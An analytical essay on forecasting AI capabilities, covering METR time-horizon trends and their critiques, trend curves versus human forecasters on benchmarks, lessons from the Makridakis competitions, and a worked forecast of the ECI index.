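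Longer windows did better in the technology hindcasts because they average out more noise. But they make forecasts worse if the process has changed, and Ho and colleagues found a break in early 2024 using a much wider set of benchmarks. That is a good reason to give the recent rate more weight than METR did in 2025, but not to use the 89-day rate alone, because a burst of rapid progress from a new training method can end. A compromise between the long-run and recent rates would have been sensible in 2025 too, since weighting them equally halved the error of METR's main trend.

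### Does the fitting method create the trend?

Some critics suspect that the exponential trend comes from METR's method. The most direct criticism is in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), which claims that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve to each model's results.

To illustrate the suspicion, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Solving one more task then raises the score by 10 percentage points and doubles the time horizon. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the time horizon doubles every six months, even though the scores grow linearly.

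METR's real tasks behave somewhat like this. The post estimated time horizons from each model's overall success rate and the list of task lengths, without using data on which tasks the model had solved, and got the same trend. A commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5's success rate was 75%, only 9 percentage points above o3's, but its time horizon was about three times as long.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve was not responsible for the exponential growth, which still appeared when a deliberately crude straight line replaced the curve. Another commenter estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author accepted that the logistic fit probably didn't matter.

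The specific charge is therefore wrong, but the broader one has some merit. The METR employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a log scale and scores on them rising at a roughly constant rate. METR chose the spread of tasks, but the steady rise in scores is a finding about AI that could have been otherwise. If models had stopped solving new tasks for a year, the time horizon would have stopped growing, whatever curve METR fitted. Extrapolating the time horizon therefore means predicting that scores on the tasks will keep rising at about the same rate.

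The post's other criticism is harder to answer. Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained frontier models' time horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours and on none of the six or so that took two to four. Those few failures lowered its time horizon to 59 minutes, and every forecast in the scoring table above starts from that model. Most of the tasks in this range involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which AI companies train for heavily. A company could raise its time horizon a lot by improving on a handful of similar tasks, even without trying to influence METR's results.

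### Uneven difficulty and uncertain task lengths

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential trend. They estimate each model's time horizon without using release dates, so the rise over time is an empirical result. But they dispute whether each doubling means the same thing.

To compare their more flexible curves with the standard method, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Their predictions were better on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the standard method draws a sloping line through tasks of roughly equal difficulty. For some of these models, the new time horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

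The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. The frontier crossed most of that stretch during the year, going from a time horizon of 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for o1. But the flat stretch can't explain the later growth from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a doubling every 97 days, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

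Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original log time horizons. METR's plot may therefore show general ability on these tasks better than it shows time horizons in the strict sense. A forecaster could extrapolate it as an ability index, much like the ECI, and be more careful about converting the result into hours.

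Errors in the human times could distort the estimated growth rate more. About 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, so experts estimated their length. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have human timings, according to a statistician who works with METR. METR acknowledges in a note that a systematic error in the expert estimates could bias the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the estimates were double the true times and Opus 4.6's true time horizon were only 360 minutes, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 134 days instead of 97.

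Kwa and colleagues at METR found a similar distortion when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using existing estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 on METR's own tasks. They then timed people on four problems labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time needed for easy problems had made the early models' time horizons too short, so growth looked faster than it was.

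### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters think the doubling time will shrink, and Kwa and colleagues give an argument that it eventually must. If an AI could do any task that people can do, however long, with at least 50% success, its time horizon would be infinite. Time horizons would have to grow faster than any exponential to become infinite by a particular date.

The argument is sound, but it gives no date. It also depends on someone building such a system, and until then the time horizon could grow exponentially, or faster or slower than that. Kwa and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date, but it matched the data poorly.

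Small changes in the doubling time can make a large difference to long-range forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. At a constant rate, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 4 × (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1 = 26 months, and infinitely many would take only 40. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. Yet after three doublings, the accelerating series is only five weeks ahead of the constant one, a gap that releasing a strong model slightly early would also produce.

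*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's data, examines this problem with a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model together. Ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic means accelerating growth, a power law allows growth to accelerate or slow, and an S-curve levels off.

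All four curves fitted about equally well, even when tested by predicting each observation from the others. This test is easier than a real forecast because the remaining data include results from before and after the missing one. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The table shows when three of the curves reach two distant time horizons.

| Curve for ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
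|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |

Using the quadratic instead of the straight line moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon 10 months earlier and the date for a 125-year horizon two and a half years earlier. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon. The intervals are too narrow because each covers only the uncertainty within a single curve, not the uncertainty about which curve is right. As the author acknowledges, they are also too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact.

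These dates aren't directly comparable with METR's. A time horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025 that doubles every 4.3 months would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month, in the autumn of 2027, so the table's "month" appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The estimate stayed exactly where the initial assumptions had put it, which means the data contained almost no information about the date.

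Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the reanalysis left out older models, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole history best. The author added the older data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none fitted a visible bend in the series well. The added data mostly raised the existing question of whether the trend changed in 2024, though a longer history could in principle help distinguish the curves.

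The reanalysis also claims that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long, but this claim is much less well supported. The METR statistician had built a similar model that gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The reanalysis's stricter definition of 80% success also affects long-range forecasts less than the choice of curve does. It delays the forecast date for a one-month time horizon by 20 months on the straight line and 11 months on the quadratic.

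Forecasts of more distant milestones are even more sensitive. A model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. According to the METR note, changing that parameter can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value. A forecast that depends so heavily on this parameter is closer to a judgement about AI research than to an extrapolation, and forecasters should present it that way.

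### The limit of METR's tasks

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but every task set has a longest task. METR's 228 tasks run up to about 30 hours. To measure a model's time horizon well, METR needs many tasks near the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it has few tasks at the long end of this range.

Beyond that point, the estimate depends on extending the fitted success curve past the data. Suppose the curve's slope β is 1 and a model succeeds on six of ten 30-hour tasks. Its estimated time horizon would be 45 hours. With one more success, the estimate would rise to 70 hours.

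METR's original series effectively reached this limit in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated at 16 hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian treat that as the end of the original plot. A lower bound can still be evidence against forecasts of slow growth. For March, when METR evaluated the model, the 212-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet implied a time horizon of under 4 hours, and the 104-day trend implied about 13 or 14 hours. But the measurement can't show whether a forecast of 40 hours for the same model is right or far too high.

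METR has since added longer tasks, which should allow measurements beyond the old limit, but it can't simply add those measurements to the old series. It would need to run enough older models on the new tasks to show whether a jump came from the models or from the change of tasks.

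## Trend curves compared with human forecasters

A forecaster can ask people what they expect instead of extending a curve. People can use information that a curve leaves out, such as rumours about the next model, but they can also misread it. Forecasts of scores at the end of 2025 allow an unusually direct comparison, because a published curve and a large survey covered the same three benchmarks.

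AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly followers of its newsletter and social media posts. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were AI enthusiasts, many of them worried about the technology, and they don't represent AI researchers or the public.

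### Three benchmarks forecast both ways

Pimpale and colleagues produced the curve by extrapolating Elo ratings from release dates and converting them into benchmark scores. They published it about a month after the survey closed. The table uses their January 2026 forecasts for the best public setups, except on RE-Bench, where they forecast only simple setups. Errors are in brackets, and the skill scores compare them with the errors of a forecast of no change from the starting score.

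| Benchmark | Starting score | Curve | Survey median | Outcome | Skill of curve | Skill of survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% (6.1) | 88% (7.1) | 80.9% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% (16) | 62% (20) | 82% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (0.40) | 1.1 (0.03) | 1.13 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The trend curve was slightly more accurate than the human forecasters on the first two benchmarks and much less accurate on RE-Bench. All six forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change, but some of their skill scores depend heavily on the starting score.

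While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A "no change" forecast from that score would have missed by only 9.2 points, and using it as the baseline lowers the curve's skill from 0.76 to 0.34 and the survey's from 0.73 to 0.23. AI Digest's interim report, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), doesn't accept o3's score because it counted the best of five attempts at each problem, and a programmer normally can't check attempts against the hidden tests to find the best one. The best single-attempt score by the end of December, 62%, is probably the fairest baseline. It gives a skill of 0.68 for the curve and 0.62 for the survey.

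Using the 85% forecast from the paper's introduction would also raise the curve's skill, from 0.34 to 0.55 when measured from o3's score.

The starting score for Cybench was out of date too. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45% lowers the skill to 0.57 for the curve and 0.46 for the survey. The outcome comes from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them.

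RE-Bench is the least fair comparison of the three. The curve's forecast of 0.73 was for models whose testers had made little effort to get the best performance from them. The equivalent forecast on SWE-bench Verified was 54%, which would have missed the record by 27 points, slightly worse than a forecast of no change. A curve fitted to results from better setups would presumably have come closer on RE-Bench as well.

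The RE-Bench outcome is also incomplete, covering only five of the seven tasks. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The missing tasks probably wouldn't change which forecast was closer, though. The curve would be closer than the survey only if the average over all seven tasks were below 0.915, which would require Gemini 3 Pro to average less than 0.38 on the missing two. The record score also passed the human expert level about a year before Pimpale and colleagues' median date, though within their very wide interval.

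### FrontierMath and OSWorld

The survey also covered two benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues did not forecast. On FrontierMath, the record at the time was 2%, the median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The forecast therefore had a skill of 0.98, though much of that was luck.

OpenAI's announcement of o3 also raised the FrontierMath record to about 24%. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about a third of respondents had answered by then. Their median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low, while the later respondents' median was about 10 points too high. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but it must mean points, because o3's score had already exceeded the early group's median.) The median of all respondents happened to be almost exactly right. The early group had a skill of about 0.2 and the later group about 0.4,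 each measured against the record it knew about.

Even the later group's skill is uncertain, because the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests and the outcome came from Epoch AI's, where o3 had scored only about 19%. With 19% as the starting score, that group's skill would rise to about 0.5.

Epoch AI's analyst also overreacted to o3. In May 2025 the analyst expected the best score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. The analyst reasoned in part that AI should soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, which make up half the benchmark. But the official difficulty levels proved a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

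On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the record started at 24.5%, the median forecast was 60% and the outcome was 72.6%, for a skill of 0.74. Epoch AI had initially recorded the outcome as 66.3%. With that figure, the error would have been half as large and the skill 0.85. Some of the gain may not come from better models, because an update in July 2025 altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

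### Who extrapolated, and how they did

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so their reasons are only tentative evidence. Epoch AI thinks the median Cybench forecast was too low partly because some respondents didn't extrapolate. They said the tasks looked hard, without explaining how that led to a number. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The trend curve, which reflected neither argument, was 4 points closer to the actual score than the median forecast was.

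On RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than others did, and the outcome of 1.13 fell in that range. Those with higher forecasts expected companies to train their models heavily for such tasks, while those with lower forecasts gave hardly any reasons. The people who extrapolated disagreed with one another, and it wasn't always clear what data they had used. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average Epoch AI considers possible, which an S-curve with a sensible ceiling would rule out.

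Extrapolation was less helpful on SWE-bench Verified. Several people argued that scores had reached the steep part of an S-curve and would soon be near 90%, much as the published curve predicted. Epoch AI agreed with most of their arguments and was puzzled that scores had stopped rising near 81%. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, but OpenAI's later audit makes them a likely explanation.

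The respondents were less overconfident than forecasters are often said to be. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time overall, with 87% on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The 684 intervals are not independent tests, because everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes. Also, only about two-fifths of those who answered gave a valid interval.

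The respondents also underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents who gave reasons had assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year.

An outdated starting figure explains about half of the miss, measured on a log scale. The survey gave total revenue as $4.7 billion, partly based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from Epoch AI's figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the trend that forecasters had extended. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals on this question contained the actual figure.

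### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compared the scenario with what had happened so far. It calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 meant that real progress had matched the scenario's pace. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year of real progress had covered what the scenario expected in about eight months.

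The project averaged over categories to limit the weight of computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives an overall figure of 0.75.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The prediction missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, so the scenario's skill was −3.2. The best score was still below 85% at the end of 2025.

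The grade for time horizons is less clear because of an error in the scenario's original chart. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on that chart, which is the better comparison for judging what readers saw at the time. The model itself is better tested against a central trajectory from the project's own model, and the time horizon grew at 1.04 times that pace. The scenario predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, close to the actual figure of about $20 billion, though it drew on several months more information than the AI Digest respondents had.

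A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. But it left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing old predictions makes sense for judging the current pace, but it means comparing the two grades doesn't show how much reality has caught up with the scenario. The forecasters graded themselves both times, although they published their individual results for 2025, which makes those easier to check.

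### Experts and superforecasters

Other groups of forecasters have usually expected much slower progress than AI Digest's respondents did. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI scores by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%. The MATH record started at about 7%, so the forecasters predicted only about 6 of the 43 points gained. In 2022 Steinhardt and his colleagues made their own forecasts for 2023, accounting for the supply of training data and progress in algorithms.

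The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also began in 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The table shows the average probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

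| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts assigned the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, so superforecasters' general skill didn't carry over to AI.

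The tournament also compared people with simple algorithms. Individuals failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted "no change" or one that extrapolated the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. This is some of the best evidence for extrapolation over human judgement, but most of it isn't about AI. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and "no change" would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

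The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In late 2025 the institute asked them about the hardest programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

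The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but the benchmark is small. According to a reader's comment on that post, the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The previous leaders had solved one problem each and three between them. The 2026 question can't resolve below 33%, so the median expert's skill against "no change" is at most 0.27, and it would fall further if a later model scored higher.

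The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon also look low. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, asked what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That exceeded the public's forecast with almost eight months of the year left.

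Counting from the start of the survey, the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days and the superforecasters' implies 209. Both are close to METR's original trend of 212 days, which had already proved too slow. Extending METR's 131-day trend for models since 2023 would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. The panellists may not have calculated a trend, but extending the 212-day one would have given nearly the same forecasts as theirs.

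### When people extrapolate too

Some human forecasts are openly extrapolations. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She noted that the best ECI score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and predicted 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what a straight line gives. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, so her forecast was doing well, but if it proves accurate, the straight line will be about as accurate.

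She forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. That implied a doubling about every five months from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes. Within weeks, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR's updated trend was faster.

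When people adjust their forecasts to follow the latest trend, their errors probably have the same causes as the curve's. The end-2025 results fit that pattern, with the curve and the survey both too high on SWE-bench Verified and both too low on Cybench and RE-Bench. Averaging them would therefore have been less accurate on every benchmark than using whichever was closer. AI 2027 also overestimated SWE-bench progress, but this adds little independent evidence because the same faulty benchmark questions could explain all three overestimates.

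Three benchmarks are also far too few to show which method forecasts better. To put the errors on a common scale, we can divide each by the error of a "no change" forecast. The survey's average error is then 0.19 lower than the curve's, but the standard error of that difference is 0.25, so the advantage could easily be chance. All of it comes from the unfair comparison on RE-Bench. The outcomes also aren't independent, since Claude Opus 4.5 set the records on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and releasing it six weeks later could have changed both results.

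The survey also had the advantage of combining hundreds of forecasts, while the curve was a single method. Taking the median made human forecasts much better in the tournament, and combining several curves might help too, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. A curve's apparent advantage over human judgement depends at least as much on which people it is compared with as on whether their forecasts are combined. AI Digest's respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, while the forecasts of professional forecasters and expert panels were usually too low.

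The survey's respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore may not carry over to bigger questions, although the AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' record would "naively" suggest human-level AI around 2030. The two groups could expect different dates because they disagreed about how much benchmark scores mean, even if they agreed about what next year's scores would be.

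AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January and collected forecasts for the end of the year, so they can't receive final scores until then. A fair comparison would use only trend curves that were published by 25 January and began from the same starting scores.

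## How much weight to give a trend forecast

Neither trend extrapolation nor human judgment has a long enough record on AI for a forecaster to rely on it alone. The forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the trend, what to combine it with, and how quickly to lose confidence at longer horizons. Most of the general evidence on these choices comes from forecasting competitions that used business and economic data.

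### What the Makridakis competitions found

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run several contests, the M competitions, in which entrants forecast the hidden final values of many time series. The first, in 1982, used 1,001 series. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a page from the organisers' research centre, lists among that contest's conclusions that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and that combined forecasts were on average more accurate than the individual forecasts in them. Both conclusions came up again repeatedly in later contests.

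The M3 forecasting competition, in 2000, had 3,003 series, 645 of them yearly, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. A simple method called Theta did best, with an average percentage error of 13.0%. It fits a straight line to the series but extends it at only half the slope, starting from a smoothed recent level. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) puts Theta's advantage over a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast at 2.46 percentage points, which is a skill of only 0.16.

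M4 followed with 100,000 series. Of its 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, according to *The M4 Competition* (2018). All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods, and only one entry beat a forecast of no change. But the winner, a complicated hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an error 9.4% below the benchmark's.

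*Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, by Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, reports that machine-learning methods beat statistical ones in the M5 forecasting contest. M5 used Walmart sales data, which gave the methods thousands of related series to learn from. People forecasting AI benchmarks have only a handful of short series, so the earlier contests are a better guide for them.

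### Damped trends

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, put damping first among the principles they drew from these contests. As in the damped Holt method, each period's expected gain is φ times the one before, so a current gain of b adds up over τ periods to

b × φ(1 − φ^τ) / (1 − φ)

The table applies this to a trend of 14 ECI points a year. The last column halves the slope throughout, as Theta does.

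| Years ahead | Undamped gain | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 | Half the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 7 |
| 3 | 42 | 34.1 | 27.3 | 21 |
| 5 | 70 | 51.6 | 37.6 | 35 |

With φ = 0.8, the forecast keeps 80% of the undamped gain after one year and 54% after five.

One reason to shrink a trend is that the forecaster has measured it badly. In the random walk with drift, with true drift μ, yearly noise K and m past changes, the squared error is smallest when the forecaster keeps this share of the estimated drift:

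share = 1 / (1 + (K/μ)²/m)

For aluminium, whose noise was four times its drift, a forecaster with five past changes should keep only 24% of the estimated trend. The ECI's half-yearly gains since autumn 2023 average 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. By the same formula, a forecaster with six of these gains should keep 96% of the estimated trend.

The ECI therefore needs much less damping than the series in the competitions. Castle and colleagues could imitate M4's yearly data by simulating growth of about 3% a year with noise of 6% or more. When they raised the simulated growth from 1% to 5%, a method that halves the trend fell further behind a broader combination, and the gap in error grew from under 1% to 12%.

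The other reason to damp a forecast is that trends fade. AI progress may well slow too, but damping allows only for a slowdown, and the one clear break in the ECI so far was a speedup.

### Combining forecasts

Castle and colleagues trace the case for averaging forecasts to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. The combination has the smallest error variance when the weight on the first forecast is

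w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second forecast gets the rest. In the table, the better forecast has a typical error of 4 points and the worse one 6.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

When the errors are independent, even an equally weighted average is more accurate than the better forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the equally weighted average is less accurate than the better forecast, and the formula gives the worse forecast a weight of −0.64 to cancel the error they share. Using that weight is risky when the correlation is uncertain. If the correlation were really 0.6, the same weights would give an error of 5.2.

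Estimated weights are also noisy. Suppose two methods are equally good, with independent errors, and the forecaster has five past errors for each. Weights calculated from those errors would fall between 12% and 88% in 95% of cases, and would make the combined error about 8% larger than equal weights would. In the first row of the table, knowing the best weights exactly reduces the error by only about 8%. With so short a record, estimating the weights can easily add as much error as perfect weights would remove, so equal weights are the sensible default unless one method is clearly bad.

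*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 50 years of research, says that combining forecasts reduces the risk of picking a single "best" one and draws on information from different sources. Combining several curves fitted to the same series offers little of the second benefit, because every future shock affects all of them. For example, the errors of two random-walk forecasts for a year ahead, one based on the last 4 half-yearly gains and the other on the last 10, have a correlation of 0.89. If the drift has been constant, the best combination gives all the weight to the longer window. Averaging over windows is still a reasonable precaution against a change in the trend, but it can't replace a different kind of evidence, such as a forecast based on planned computing power or the judgement of people who haven't simply extended the same curve.

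### A forecast for the ECI

The steps below produce forecasts of the top ECI score 12 and 36 months after September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra stood at 167.

The forecaster first chooses a scale for extrapolating the trend. The ECI has risen at a roughly constant rate in points, so the forecaster can use the raw index. The forecaster would use the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the log-odds of a benchmark score. The forecaster should also specify which edition of the index will be used to judge the forecast.

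The baseline forecast assumes that the average past gain of 13.7 points a year continues, which gives 181 for September 2027 and 208 for September 2029. Recent gains were faster, at 15.2 points a year over the last two years and 17.0 over the last year. Forecasts based on these three rates differ by at most 3 points 12 months ahead, but by up to 10 points 36 months ahead.

In a hindcast of the three half-yearly outcomes for which the methods differ, using all past gains gave an average error of 1.9 points and using only the last two gave 2.6. This is a slight reason to use all past gains. Forecasts 12 months ahead from spring 2024 and the three following half-years would have been too low by 15.8, 2.6, 0.3 and 4.9 points, so damping would have made each one worse. The data cover only three years, so they can't be used to test a 36-month forecast.

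The interval formula for technology costs gives 80% ranges of plus or minus 8 points at 12 months and 17 points at 36 months. Farmer and Lafond's squared errors on real technologies were about twice what that formula implies, and matching them would widen the ranges to plus or minus 11 and 23 points. Those errors already include the effect of breaks in trend, because the series sometimes changed course and Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks separately. A forecaster who widens the range to match these errors and then adds an allowance for breaks counts the same risk twice.

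The alternative is to keep the narrower range and allow for breaks in the trend explicitly. The ECI has had one clear break in three years, and METR's longer series has had perhaps one in seven years. A 20% chance of a break each year is a defensible guess. The weight on the existing trend is then 0.8 after one year, 0.8³ = 0.51 after three and 0.33 after five. The table assumes that a break is equally likely to halve or double the growth rate and comes midway through the forecast.

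| | September 2027 | September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 181 | 208 |
| 80% range if the trend continues | 173–189 | 192–225 |
| Weight on the trend | 80% | 51% |
| Growth halves midway | 177 | 198 |
| Growth doubles midway | 188 | 229 |
| Combined median | 181 | 210 |
| Combined 80% range | 173–190 | 189–234 |

Halving the weight on the trend moves the 36-month median by only about 2 points, because some of the possible changes would raise the forecast and others would lower it. The main effect is to widen the range to 45 points, close to the 47 points implied by technology costs. The 45-point range runs from 1.6 to 4.9 years of progress at the past rate. At 12 months, allowing for breaks in the trend makes little difference. The range based on technology costs, 170 to 192, is probably safer there, because one of the four hindcasts missed by 16 points.

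A forecaster can add judgement to a trend forecast in two ways. One is to treat a speedup as more likely than a slowdown. Making it three times as likely raises the average 36-month forecast by about 4 points. The other is to average the trend forecast with a panel's own forecast. If a panel that had not extended the curve expected 175 in September 2027, weighting the two forecasts equally would give 178. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion and trends side by side, though they point out that for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

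Finally, the forecaster publishes the whole dated distribution and the separate forecasts that went into it, then scores each of them once the outcome is known. Without separate scores, nobody can tell whether the judgement improved on the trend.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

The main argument for adjusting a trend forecast upwards is that AI is starting to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. If better models speed up the work on their successors, capability growth could accelerate.

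Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms) > 1

They take the return to research as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of ECI points from a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

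Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them four times as productive, compared with little or no clear benefit 16 ECI points earlier. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

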